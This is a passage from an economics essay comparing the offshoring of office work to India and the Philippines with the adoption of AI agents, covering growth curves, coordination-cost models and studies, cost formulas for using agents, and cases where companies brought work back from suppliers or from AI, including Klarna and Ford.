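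Call centres also got quicker feedback. Managers could listen in on calls and read performance figures as they came in, so they could judge a trial within weeks. An accounting firm could run only one proper trial a year. The New York firm described in the Journal of Accountancy quadrupled the number of tax returns it sent to India after one season. That was quick for the trade, but the firm still kept 85 per cent of its returns at home.

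Software suppliers had another advantage, because many of their programmers had already worked in the clients' offices. Accountants knew much less about the people who would handle their returns, and visiting India was slow and expensive. Boomer advised the suppliers handling tax returns to open centres in the United States where partners of accounting firms could meet them.

AI agents should remove much of the delay on the supplier's side, because the supplier doesn't have to recruit and train a new team for every contract. Customers will still want to run trials.

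### Fitting a curve

New ways of working often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of workers at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the moment when N reaches half the ceiling, and r is the proportional growth rate while N is still small. The proportional growth rate at any size is r(1 − N/K), so it falls to r/2 when the industry reaches half its ceiling. The industry reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling (ln 9)/r years before t₀ and 90 per cent (ln 9)/r years after it, so growing from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2(ln 9)/r years, or about 4.4/r.

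The Indian industry's headcount grew by 28.5 per cent a year between 1999–2000 and 2004–05. In the formula, r is the natural logarithm of 1.285, or 0.25. With that value, going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling would take about 18 years.

Growth did slow down in both countries, as the curve predicts.

| Series | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Indian software and service exports (in dollars) | 1989–90 to 2000–01 | 46% |
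| | 2000–01 to 2009–10 | 26% |
| | 2009–10 to 2019–20 | 11% |
| | 2019–20 to 2024–25 | 9% |
| Indian industry staff | 1999–2000 to 2004–05 | 28.5% |
| | 2004–05 to 2009–10 | 18% |
| | 2009–10 to 2019–20 | 7% |
| | 2019–20 to 2024–25 | 6% |
| Philippine industry staff | 2004 to 2010 | 34% |
| | 2010 to 2016 | 14% |
| | 2016 to 2025 | 6% |

Nobody knows in advance the ceiling at which employment will stop growing. The central bank's totals for the Philippine industry were 94,488 workers in 2004 and 536,128 in 2010. A forecaster in 2010 could have drawn a logistic curve exactly through both points with any ceiling above the 2010 total.

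| Assumed ceiling | r | Years from 10% to 90% | Year it reaches 90% | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.40 | 11 | 2015 | 1.0 million |
| 2 million | 0.33 | 13 | 2020 | 2.0 million |
| 5 million | 0.31 | 14 | 2024 | 4.6 million |

The three curves give roughly the same duration for the change, but their estimates of how many people it will involve differ almost fivefold. The middle curve would have come close to IBPAP's 2025 figure of 1.89 million. Even that curve rises too early, giving 1.46 million people for 2016, when the industry had 1.15 million.

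With the 2025 figure included, the estimated duration also depends on the ceiling. A curve drawn through the 2004 and 2025 figures takes 16 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of a ceiling of 2 million, 23 years if the ceiling is 3 million and 27 years if it is 5 million. The 2 million curve fits best, since it gives 1.17 million for 2016, while the 3 million curve gives only 0.71 million.

That ceiling is uncertain. A curve fitted in 2020, when the Philippine industry grew by less than 2 per cent, would have suggested that growth was almost over, but the industry added 570,000 jobs over the next five years. Of the series here, only the off-site share of Indian exports has a known ceiling, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. It took up to twice as long as the 18 years that r = 0.25 implies.

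Researchers' estimates of how much work could move abroad are a poor guide to how much eventually does. Blinder counted 28.9 million offshorable jobs in the United States alone, but India and the Philippines together had only about 7.7 million people in these industries in 2025, including those who served European and domestic customers. Blinder's total included factory work, and other countries took some of the jobs. Even so, growth had fallen to single-digit percentages while most of the work that could have moved was still at home.

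### Why it looked like a takeover

The number of American tax returns prepared in India rose twentyfold between 2002 and 2003, from about 1,000 to about 20,000. A handful of suppliers could account for the whole increase, as SurePrep alone handled 7,000 returns that year. Growth then slowed, and the 2006 total was at most 360,000. If the number had kept rising twentyfold each year, it would have reached 160 million by then, more than all the returns that Americans filed.

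Software followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Exports grew by 51 per cent in 1998–99, to $2.65 billion. Nine more years at that rate would have taken them to about $110 billion, but the Lok Sabha's *Exports in I.T. Sector* (2010) gives $40.4 billion for 2007–08. Nasscom had assumed growth would slow when it forecast $50 billion by 2008, and the industry still reached that figure about two years late.

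Mistakes in arithmetic could make growth look even faster. The Institute for Labor Studies found that call centres in its sample grew from 452 workers to 1,571 in a little over three years, which it described as about 70 per cent a year. It seems to have divided the total percentage increase by the number of years. Compound growth over 3.4 years, the average age of the firms, was about 44 per cent a year. Using 44 per cent instead of 70 in the 4.4/r formula lengthens the transition from 8 years to 12.

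Forecasts a few years ahead could be accurate. In *An Analysis of the Philippine Business Process Outsourcing Industry*, Magtibay-Ramos, Estrada and Felipe (2007) predicted that the industry would employ 500,000 to 600,000 people in 2010, and the central bank counted 536,128.

Longer forecasts tended to be too high. In 1999 consultants expected the world market for remote office services to grow from $10 billion to $200 billion, according to domain-b's *Nasscom on Indian software industry*. The Lok Sabha heard that Nasscom estimated the BPO market for 2012 at $48–50 billion, though the two definitions of the market may differ. In about 2014, Oxford Business Group's *The Philippines' business process outsourcing sector expands into high-value services* reported that IBPAP thought the Philippine industry could employ 3.3 million people within 15 years. IBPAP now expects 1.94 million in 2026,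 and Nearshore Americas reports that IBPAP has lowered its forecast for 2028.

The most jobs appeared in years of slower percentage growth. The Philippine industry grew by 46 per cent in 2005, adding about 43,500 workers, and by 4 per cent in 2025, adding about 70,000.

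## Coordination costs: the theory and the studies of real projects

Economists argue that much office work stayed in the home country because of the cost of dividing work between people who are far apart. That cost is trivial for some tasks and larger than the wage saving for others.

### Why firms do their own work

In the 1930s the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies have employees instead of buying every service they need. Buying has costs beyond the price, because the buyer has to find a supplier, check its reputation, agree on terms and watch the results. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm does the work itself when that is cheaper than the supplier's price plus the transaction costs. Oliver Williamson later refined the theory.

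Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* uses payroll as an example. In 1937, a factory that wanted another company to run its payroll had to find one in the phone book, ask around about its reputation, and have the payroll company's staff visit to find out how many hours each person had worked. Walking down the hall to the factory's own payroll office was much easier. By 2007, the factory could do all of this online, and outsourcing payroll made sense.

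AI could raise or lower transaction costs. An agent can research a supplier in seconds and check everything it delivers, but a fraudster can also use AI to invent a supplier, complete with a website and satisfied customers. Noahpinion adds that a human contractor behaves much the same from month to month, while today's AI systems are less consistent, so a client might have to keep checking them. If that gets expensive, companies may prefer to run their own agents and buy less from outside. Transaction costs therefore affect who operates the agents, which is a separate question from how many people the agents replace.

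### Which tasks move

*Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) presents the standard model of which tasks go abroad. It focuses on where the tasks are done and ignores whether an outside supplier or the firm's own foreign office does them.

They split production into a large number of small tasks and line these up from the easiest to do from abroad to the hardest. The letter i, which runs from 0 to 1, gives a task's place in the line. Every task takes the same amount of labour at home. Abroad, task i takes βt(i) times as much. Here t(i) is the difficulty of that particular task, and β is a factor common to all tasks that falls when communications improve. The product βt(i) is never less than 1. If w is the wage at home and w* the wage abroad, the firm moves task i when

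βt(i)w* < w

It keeps moving tasks until it reaches one, called I, where the two sides are equal. Moving that last task saves nothing.

A junior accountant in India earned about a quarter of the American wage in the early 2000s, so under the rule a firm should move any task that takes less than four times as much labour in India. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg price all the extra labour at the foreign wage, but in practice managers at home put in much of the extra time. If a task takes twice as long in India and also needs half an hour of an equally paid American's time for each hour it used to take at home, the firm saves nothing.

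As an invented example of the savings the model implies, suppose foreign wages are a quarter of home wages, β is 1, and t(i) = 1 + 9i, so the easiest task takes as much labour abroad as at home and the hardest takes ten times as much. The firm then moves the easiest third of its tasks. It saves an average of 37.5 per cent on those tasks, half the 75 per cent wage gap, and its total labour bill falls by 12.5 per cent.

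If better communications cut β by a fifth, the firm moves 44 per cent of its tasks and its total saving rises to 17.8 per cent. About four-fifths of the increase comes from tasks that were already abroad and have become cheaper to manage, so a count of newly moved jobs would miss most of the benefit.

In the model, those savings mean that easier offshoring can raise the pay of the workers whose tasks are leaving. Firms that use a lot of this labour save the most, so they expand and want more of it for the tasks still done at home. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. Two other effects can outweigh it. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and the price of those firms' goods may fall. The productivity effect is weakest when firms have moved few tasks, so the risk to workers' pay is greatest early on.

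The model doesn't specify what makes a task hard to move. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg mention work that is difficult to describe in rules, work that people have to deliver in person, and output that is hard to transmit. They also cite research that separates knowledge people can write down from knowledge they pick up through shared experience. These difficulties are not the same as a need for skill. Preparing a simple tax return, for example, requires training but follows published rules.

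### Broadband in France

If coordination costs hold outsourcing back, easier communication should increase it. The introduction of broadband in France between 1999 and 2007 was a good test of this. France Télécom, the main phone company, had to upgrade each local telephone exchange before firms nearby could connect, so some cities waited years longer than others. The connected cities had a quarter of the country's workers in 2000 and 80 per cent by 2003.

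Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues (2021), in *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing*, argue that the order in which French cities got broadband depended mainly on population density and had little to do with how local businesses were doing. They therefore compared cities of similar density in the same département (roughly, a county) that got broadband at different times. Their data cover the whole French private workforce and include both what firms spent on subcontractors and which occupations they employed directly.

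In the published version, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) report that connected firms spent more on outsourcing and directly employed a narrower range of occupations. Jobs outside a firm's main business became concentrated in specialist companies. These included IT specialists and consultants as well as cleaners, security guards and drivers. When firms outsourced their work, people in skilled occupations earned more, while those in low-skilled occupations earned less.

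This is stronger evidence than a correlation between internet use and outsourcing, but it doesn't isolate coordination costs. Cleaning can't be done remotely, so broadband must have affected the outsourcing of cleaners in some other way. It may have made suppliers easier to find and supervise. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that broadband made firms more productive, which could have helped them grow, and bigger firms tend to outsource more. According to Bocconi, one researcher's university, broadband also encouraged people to start outsourcing companies, which would have given clients more choice.

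The work also stayed in France, much as work that Blinder had expected to go to India stayed in America. When working at a distance gets easier, firms may use that to work with someone in the next town rather than abroad.

### Delay in software projects

The most detailed measurements of coordination at a distance come from software, because programmers' tools record who changed what and when. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) examined two departments at the telecoms equipment maker Lucent. Department A had about 145 people in Britain, Germany and India, and Department B had about 90 in the American Midwest and Ireland.

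Both departments organised their programming around change requests, each asking for a new feature or a repair. For every change made over two years, Herbsleb and Mockus measured the days between the first and last edits to the code. They then compared changes that involved one site with changes that involved several.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes studied | 2,227 | 4,974 |
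| Average time, one site | about 5 days | about 7 days |
| Average time, several sites | 12.7 days | 18 days |

Changes that crossed sites took about two and a half times as long as changes made at one site, in both departments. Work across sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. This held even after Herbsleb and Mockus dropped every change that one person had made alone. The data didn't show that the cross-site changes were simply bigger jobs. Once the researchers allowed for the size of a change, how many parts of the program it touched and how many people worked on it, crossing sites made no significant further difference.

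They also surveyed Department A, and the answers suggest why more people got involved. In an average week, staff dealt with 16 colleagues at their own site and about 5 elsewhere. They had more trouble working out whom to contact at another site, and picked up less useful news from there in casual conversation. They had to wait for information from colleagues at either location about equally often, roughly twice a month, but the waits averaged 0.9 days for someone at the same site and 2.4 days for someone at another site.

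Staff reported that colleagues at other sites were less willing to help when the workload was heavy, though they believed they themselves helped everyone equally. They didn't report more disagreement about priorities with distant colleagues.

These figures have limits. A change may go to a second site because it needs rare expertise, and such changes could be harder in ways that a count of edits doesn't capture. The measured time also starts at the first edit, so it excludes any time people spent explaining the request beforehand. A job that takes 18 days instead of 7 doesn't cost two and a half times as much, because people work on other things while they wait.

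Time zones may matter less than expected. The ratio was the same even though the British and German offices, which had most of Department A's staff, are an hour apart, while Ireland is six hours ahead of the Midwest. This is only weak evidence, because Department A also had staff in India and the published averages don't separate the pairs of sites.

In an earlier case study from the same company, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part of a project spread over several sites was fitting the finished pieces together. They attributed this largely to the loss of informal communication. Teams had plans and written specifications, but these covered only what somebody had foreseen. When something unexpected came up, people in the same building could resolve it in the corridor, but people in different countries often didn't know there was a problem.

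Distance did not necessarily make the software worse. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista built by teams in one place with parts built by scattered teams, and found a negligible difference in failures after release. All the teams worked for Microsoft on the same product, so the result may not extend to a client and a new supplier. Still, it suggests that good organisation can keep quality up, and that distance then mostly slows the work.

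### What the client pays for

A client who sends work away takes on four kinds of cost, and they behave differently as the volume of work grows.

Specifying means describing what the client wants. It takes little effort per task when the work is repetitive and a lot when every case is different, as at the Beverly Hills accounting firm.

Transferring knowledge means teaching the supplier's staff how the client's business works. The client pays for most of this at the start, then pays again whenever trained people leave. In *A Task-Interdependency Model Of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work*, Lee and Makridis (2023) suggest a simple way to measure the effort of passing on knowledge. Suppose someone who could finish a job in 10 hours does half of it in 5 and passes the rest to an equally good colleague, who takes 8. The colleague spent the 3 extra hours understanding the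 earlier work. Dividing those 3 hours by the 5 hours of earlier work gives a context cost, d, of 0.6. People can split the work freely when d is 0, but passing it on gains nothing when d is 1, because catching up takes as long as redoing the earlier work.

Lee and Makridis prove that any context cost above zero limits how big a job a group can finish, however many people join. For a single task that people work on one after another, the limit is each person's available time divided by d. If everyone has 10 hours and d is 0.25, no number of workers can complete more than 40 hours of work. Each newcomer spends more time catching up than the last, until catching up takes all 10 hours. A company that runs a thousand copies of an agent could face the same limit. Agents read quickly, which should make d small where the context is in writing, but reading speed doesn't help with context nobody wrote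 down.

Controlling covers supervision and checking. Its cost rises with the volume of work, although a client can check a sample once it trusts the supplier.

The cost of redoing work that was wrong depends on how often the supplier fails and who pays for the repair. If the supplier fails often enough, the client may cancel the contract.

### A rule for agents

The same costs determine whether an agent is worth using. Let w now be what a firm pays a worker to do one task from start to finish, and let a be the cost of having the agent attempt it. The worker still has to specify the task and check the result, which takes a share v of the time needed to do the whole task by hand. The result is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the worker does the task by hand.

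The expected cost of using the agent is then

a + vw + (1 − p)w

The agent pays when this is less than w. Dividing by w and rearranging gives

a/w + v < p

and the saving, as a share of the old cost, is p − v − a/w.

Suppose an agent costs 2 per cent as much as the worker. If specifying the work and checking the results take a quarter of the original time and 60 per cent of the results are usable, the saving is 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.02, or 33 per cent. If specifying and checking take a tenth of the time and 90 per cent of the results are usable, the saving is 78 per cent.

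The price of the agent hardly matters in either case, since making it free would raise the savings only to 35 and 80 per cent. A cut in AI prices does little for a firm whose staff spend a quarter of their time writing instructions and reading the results. With a free agent, the rule becomes v < p, a more exact version of Gwern's test of whether you could hand the task to a person who worked for nothing.

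The rule also allows a comparison between agents and offshoring. Suppose an Indian worker costs a quarter of the home wage, specifying and checking the work take a quarter of the home worker's time, and 90 per cent of results are usable. The saving is 40 per cent, which happens to match what India's software association promised its clients. An agent that needed the same specifying and checking and produced the same share of usable results would save 63 per cent. If only two-thirds of its results were usable, it would save no more than the Indian worker.

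The calculation assumes that the worker catches every failure. Suppose that one failure in five slips through, and that each missed failure costs 20 times as much as the task, perhaps because the firm pays the wrong supplier. The 78 per cent saving falls to 40 per cent, and the 33 per cent saving becomes a loss larger than the worker's original cost. Human workers also make mistakes that nobody catches, so a fair comparison would subtract the cost of theirs. But the example shows why firms may keep checking carefully even when an agent is usually right.

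Set-up costs are missing as well. Somebody has to connect the agent to the firm's systems and write down what it needs to know. If that costs as much as paying a worker to do 200 tasks, a firm that saves 78 per cent on each task breaks even after about 256 tasks. A writer with ten tasks a month would need just over two years to break even. A bank with a million calls a year could spend a thousand times as much on set-up and recover it in about three months.

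### Retries, chains and hand-offs

Economists published several models of this choice in 2026. In one of them, from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a worker whose AI fails asks it again until the result is right, and never redoes the task by hand. Each use of AI is also free in their model. If we add the agent's cost back, the expected cost as a share of w is (v + a/w)/p. The break-even point is the same as before, but the savings are larger.

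| Share of time specifying and checking (v) | Chance of a usable result (p) | Saving if the worker redoes failures | Saving if the agent tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 78% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 33% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 8% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 0.6 | −12% | −20% |

*In every row the agent costs 2 per cent as much as the worker.*

Retrying works only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that failed because it lacks a password or misunderstood the client's rules will probably fail again. Real savings should usually lie between the two columns, as long as the worker knows when to give up.

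Demirer and colleagues are mainly interested in work with several steps. If an agent does a run of steps in a row, a worker can check only the final result. They call such a run a chain. Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check the AI once | Chance the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 are faster by hand and only step 3 should go to the AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If the AI does all three and the worker checks only the final output, one attempt takes 4 units and succeeds about 26 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), so the expected total is 15.6 units. The AI does step 2, even though it usually fails at it, because handing that step to a person would take longer than several failed attempts. The result depends heavily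 on the assumption that the worker can spot a mistake in any step from the final output, which is reasonable for a program with good tests but much less so for a set of accounts.

Chains can also make adoption jump when the technology improves only slightly. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues let AI quality rise gradually from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step only. Just above 0.92, it uses AI for both steps, even though the AI still succeeds at the hard step only about 40 per cent of the time. A forecaster who extended the trend from the middle period would miss this jump. This is one reason to take seriously the pattern Tawil described, in which years of slow adoption end suddenly.

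There is some evidence that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do, data from Anthropic on what people use it for, and lists of the steps in business processes. The steps people gave to AI tended to come in unbroken runs. Similar steps were also more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps did. Where the steps suited to AI were scattered, people used it for fewer of them. The data can't confirm that an agent performed those runs without a person checking between steps, so the link to chains is still an inference.

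The model also covers work that passes between people. In the long run, a firm can change which tasks make up each job. Demirer and colleagues assume it must pay for all the skills a job needs during every hour of that job. Suppose one task needs 3 units of skill, the next needs 1, and each takes an hour. One person doing both costs (3 + 1) × 2 = 8. Two specialists cost 3 + 1 = 4, plus 3 for each hour the first spends handing over to the second. Splitting the job is worthwhile only if the hand-off takes less than an hour and 20 minutes. Their example is a professor who wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay, because finding and briefing a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more.

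Hand-offs take little coordination at natural breaks, such as a finished design, and much more halfway through a task. The reorganisations of the 1990s created many such breaks, so the sections of work that went offshore should suit agents too. AI's effect on the remaining jobs is less clear. By taking over skilled steps, it makes broad jobs cheaper to fill, but it can also make hand-offs easier, which favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be stronger.

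### Automating part of a task

Firms can also choose how accurate an AI system to pay for. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) observe that accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. Going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more than getting to good. At some point the next improvement costs more than the labour it would save, so it is often cheapest to stop there and have people do the rest.

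They estimated this for computer vision (software that interprets images), using 420 work tasks and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurately each task must be done. For a firm building its own system, automation was worthwhile for about 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partly automating tasks. The share rose sharply when many firms could use the same system and split its development cost.

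That last condition matters more for office agents than the 11 per cent does. Vendors sell the same model to thousands of customers, so no single call centre has to pay for its development. But each customer has to pay on its own to fit the agent to its records and rules, much as offshore clients paid for knowledge transfer.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) reach a different result in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. In their model, the firm compares the full cost of a person with that of an agent, including the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage, and gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper unless a rule requires a human share. The results differ because Banerjee and colleagues take the agent's quality as given, while Li and colleagues let the firm buy more or less of it. A company that buys a finished agent is closer to the all-or-nothing case for each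 task, although its staff still have to check the output. Neither model includes the time it takes to reorganise.

### Which jobs need the most coordination

If coordination protects jobs, it would help to know which ones have most of it. Lee and Makridis built an index for American occupations from O*NET, the same government database that Blinder used. It averages six kinds of activity:

- getting information
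- monitoring processes, materials or surroundings
- processing information
- communicating with supervisors, colleagues or subordinates
- organising, planning and prioritising work
- coordinating other people's work

Jobs that score one standard deviation higher on the index pay 46 per cent more per hour on average, and the index has a correlation of 0.77 with the logarithm of median wages. Occupations that needed more coordination in the early 2000s saw slightly less growth in automation up to 2018, with a correlation of −0.18.

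The evidence on language models is shakier. In the raw data, industries with more coordination are more exposed to language models, meaning that a model could speed up a larger share of their tasks by at least half. The relationship turns negative, at −0.31, only after Lee and Makridis adjust for the skills and demographics of the workforce. They argue that the adjustment is necessary because skilled jobs are more exposed in general. But an employer deciding whether to buy an agent has to consider the whole job, including the skills it requires.

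The index is also a rough guide. A third of it consists of getting and processing information, which language models do well. A customer service agent does both all day without coordinating much with anyone. A better measure would count how often a job requires an answer from a particular person, since waiting for those answers is what slowed the programmers at Lucent.

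## Quality failures and work that was brought back

Some firms learned how much coordination a job needed only after they had outsourced it. Some companies brought offshored work back to their home country (reshoring) or back inside the firm (insourcing). Journalists often reported these reversals as failures of offshoring, and they now report similarly on companies that rehire people after replacing them with AI.

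Case reports of this kind have a known bias toward failures, because a bank that ends an Indian contract after customers complain is more newsworthy than one that renews. Failures can also go unnoticed when a company withdraws gradually, as the Beverly Hills accounting firm did with Indian tax preparation. Named cases can therefore show why work came back and how much of it did, but they can't give a failure rate.

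### Work that companies took back from suppliers

In November 2003, two and a half years after opening its Bangalore call centre, Dell stopped routing some American business customers' calls there. The Los Angeles Times' *Dell Returns Corporate Tech Support to the U.S* (2003) describes an "onslaught of complaints". Centres in Texas, Idaho and Tennessee took over calls about Optiplex desktops and Latitude notebooks. A Dell spokesman said corporate customers "didn't like the level of support", according to Computerworld's *Dell shifts some support calls to US after complaints*.

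The same spokesman told Network Computing that this was a "small process change" with no effect on jobs in either country. Calls about Dell's other products were routed as before. Dell soon denied that it had retreated. Rediff's *Dell denies moving Bangalore jobs to US* (2003) reports that the company had more than 2,000 support staff in Bangalore and Hyderabad and said it was still growing there. Dell had an interest in playing the episode down, but a change to two product lines with no layoffs looks more like sorting calls than withdrawing from India. Dell presumably sorted them by the customer's value, since a corporate customer could take a large order elsewhere.

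JPMorgan Chase's reversal was far larger and had little to do with bad service. In December 2002 the bank announced a $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its computing, with about 4,000 employees and contractors moving to IBM. The bank cancelled the contract 21 months after it took effect, Baseline reports. It took back its data centres, help desks and networks, and the staff began returning in January 2005, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase terminates IBM outsourcing contract*.

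People explained the decision in several ways. The bank had just merged with Bank One, and an executive said the merger "really changed the equation" (McDougall, 2004, *Bringing It Home*). Others credited JPMorgan's president, Jamie Dimon, who had come from Bank One and had cancelled its $2 billion contract with IBM and AT&T in 2002 (McDougall, 2004, *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form*). A consultancy quoted in Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase's excessive tech spending killed IBM outsourcing deal* thought the bank had been spending far too much on technology. In eWeek's *JPMorgan Reclaims IT*, the bank's chief information officer said outsourcing makes it too easy for each side to blame the other. None of these explanations depends on IBM's staff having done the work badly, and many of those staff had done the same work before it was outsourced. A survey that counts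 cancelled contracts as failures would still include this one.

Santander UK is a clearer case of dissatisfied customers. The bank, then called Abbey, hired a supplier in 2003 to answer calls in India and closed centres in Bradford, Derby and Warrington, affecting about 400 jobs. Its chief executive promised "better service at a competitive price", according to Information Age's *Santander to move call centres from India to UK*. Eight years later a new chief executive, Ana Botín, brought the calls back from Bangalore and Pune and said that customers preferred British call centres.

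The Independent's *UK firms decide it's time to hang up on Indian call centres* reports that Santander created 500 jobs to take those calls, bringing its British call centre staff to 2,500. If staff in both countries handled similar numbers of calls, India had been taking about a fifth of the total. MPA's *Santander brings call centres back to UK* reports that moving even that much took many months of planning, as well as spending on hiring, training, IT and redesigned offices.

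The evidence that Indian call centres caused Santander's bad service is weaker than the announcement suggested. Customers had rated the bank third worst in the UK for service, and IBTimes UK's *Santander U.K to bring call centres back to the UK* reports more than 165,000 complaints in a year. Both measures cover the whole bank, including its British staff. A proper test would compare similar calls answered in India and the UK.

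India was also getting more expensive. domain-b's *Spanish banking group Santander recalls India call centres to the UK* (2011) cites steep rises in pay and property prices as well as complaints. In the same week, New Call Telecom said it was leaving Mumbai for Lancashire after three years. It didn't expect to save much by moving, but high unemployment in Britain had made committed local staff easier to find. A client saving 40 per cent will tolerate more bad service than one saving almost nothing.

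General Motors (GM) had outsourced 90 per cent of its IT at a cost of about $3 billion a year, with Hewlett-Packard among the largest suppliers, according to a July 2012 news report that Friedman Real Estate reposted. Levin (2013), in *General Motors wants to be the ‘$150 billion startup’*, reports that a crucial computer broke down in 2011 and that GM's chief executive was shocked to learn how much responsibility outside vendors had. In February 2012 GM hired a new chief information officer, who announced that summer that GM would bring 90 per cent of the work in-house within three to five years.

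GM's plan to bring IT work back in-house required about 9,000 hires at four American centres, Lincoln Daily News reported in 2013. GM was also building two data centres, at a combined cost of $546 million including equipment. GM was aiming for a much higher in-house share than its competitors, which by its account did only about 30 per cent of their IT themselves. Henderson reported in *IT insourcing earns GM praise, but no trend expected* that observers regarded the plan as a correction by one company that had gone unusually far in outsourcing.

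### Why the total kept growing

Soon after Dell's and JPMorgan's reversals, India's back-office industry grew by about three-quarters in two years. It also survived the later reversals. The Independent's *British banks hang up on India* listed BT and Powergen with Santander among the British firms that had brought calls back to Britain, but India's IT and back-office companies added an average of about 206,000 jobs a year between 2009–10 and 2019–20. The 500 jobs Santander created in Britain equal less than one day of that growth. GM's 9,000 planned hires would equal 16 days of it even if all those jobs had come from India, and many came from elsewhere.

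These totals rule out a general retreat from outsourcing. Other clients kept arriving while a few well-known ones left. But the totals don't prove that failures were rare, because an industry that loses a tenth of its work every year can still grow by 18 per cent if it wins enough new work.

Suppliers were also learning to deal with clients' complaints by training recruits and documenting each job, while clients were learning mostly which work to keep at home. Some arrangements still failed, including Santander's, after eight years in India.

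### Klarna

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known AI case. In 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* reports that this was two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents.

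In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the cost-cutting had gone too far and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Many news outlets reported this as a defeat for AI. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that the recruitment drive had begun with two agents. They worked remotely and logged in when they chose, somewhat like Uber drivers. Siemiatkowski hoped people like them would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" employed by Klarna's outsourcing suppliers.

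If Klarna still had at least 2,000 outsourced agents, as the remark about a few thousand suggests, an assistant doing the work of 700 was doing about a quarter of the total work. It could still have handled two-thirds of the chats if it got the short, easy ones.

Eight days after the first reports, Siemiatkowski said they were wrong and that AI was getting more of the work, according to Kantrowitz's *Klarna CEO* (2025). Klarna's later figures support this, although the company calculates them itself. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reports that Klarna's estimate of the assistant's work rose to the equivalent of 800 full-time agents, even as people took on more of the complex problems. By November 2025 the estimate was 853 agents, with savings of about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Customer Experience Dive reports that Siemiatkowski has described human help as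 a "VIP experience" and still plans to rely less on outsourcing. In November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users another assistant, which handles shopping, returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

Klarna also reported that its headcount fell by 49 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025 while revenue doubled. Headcount is a poor measure of changes in customer service, because so many of the agents worked for suppliers. The company's spending is a better one. Klarna (2026) published its customer service and operations costs for the second quarter, and the other figures in this table are calculated from the growth rates in the same release.

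| Second quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations | $51 million | $58 million |
| Revenue | about $820 million | $1,042 million |
| Active customers | about 111 million | 120 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Cost per active customer | $0.46 | $0.48 |

Klarna's costs grew more slowly than its revenue but slightly faster than its number of customers. The cost figure includes operations other than customer service, and exchange rates may have inflated it. Customers were also using Klarna more, so each one may have needed more help. Even so, two years after one of the most aggressive attempts to automate customer service, costs were rising, though probably less than they would have without the AI assistant.

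### Other companies that changed their minds about AI

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced 45 call centre job cuts and said a new voice bot had reduced calls to its staff. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to keep up. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff stay. The mistake was partly about demand, because a bot can do well on every call it takes and still not free up 45 people if customers ring more often.

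Salesforce, which sells AI agents, made a much bigger reduction. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that its support staff had fallen from about 9,000 to about 5,000. Some of the people who left support moved to other roles at Salesforce, so the difference overstates how many lost their jobs.

The clearest case from 2026 is in engineering. In June, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had performed worse than expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). A Ford vice president admitted that the company had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product by feeding its design requirements to an AI system (Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*). Ford kept the tools and added people who knew what the written requirements left out. The week of the announcement,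 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a well-known survey of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. The company told Bussewitz that the improvement came from AI together with its staff's expertise.

The knowledge-transfer problem seen in outsourcing also arises with AI agents. Experts told Bussewitz that companies often have poor records of how their staff do data processing and bookkeeping, and that job descriptions omit much of what people do. A firm that sent this work to Bangalore would have found the gaps when its new supplier started asking questions. An AI agent may not ask, and the person who knew the answer may have left by the time the errors appear.

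### How common AI reversals are

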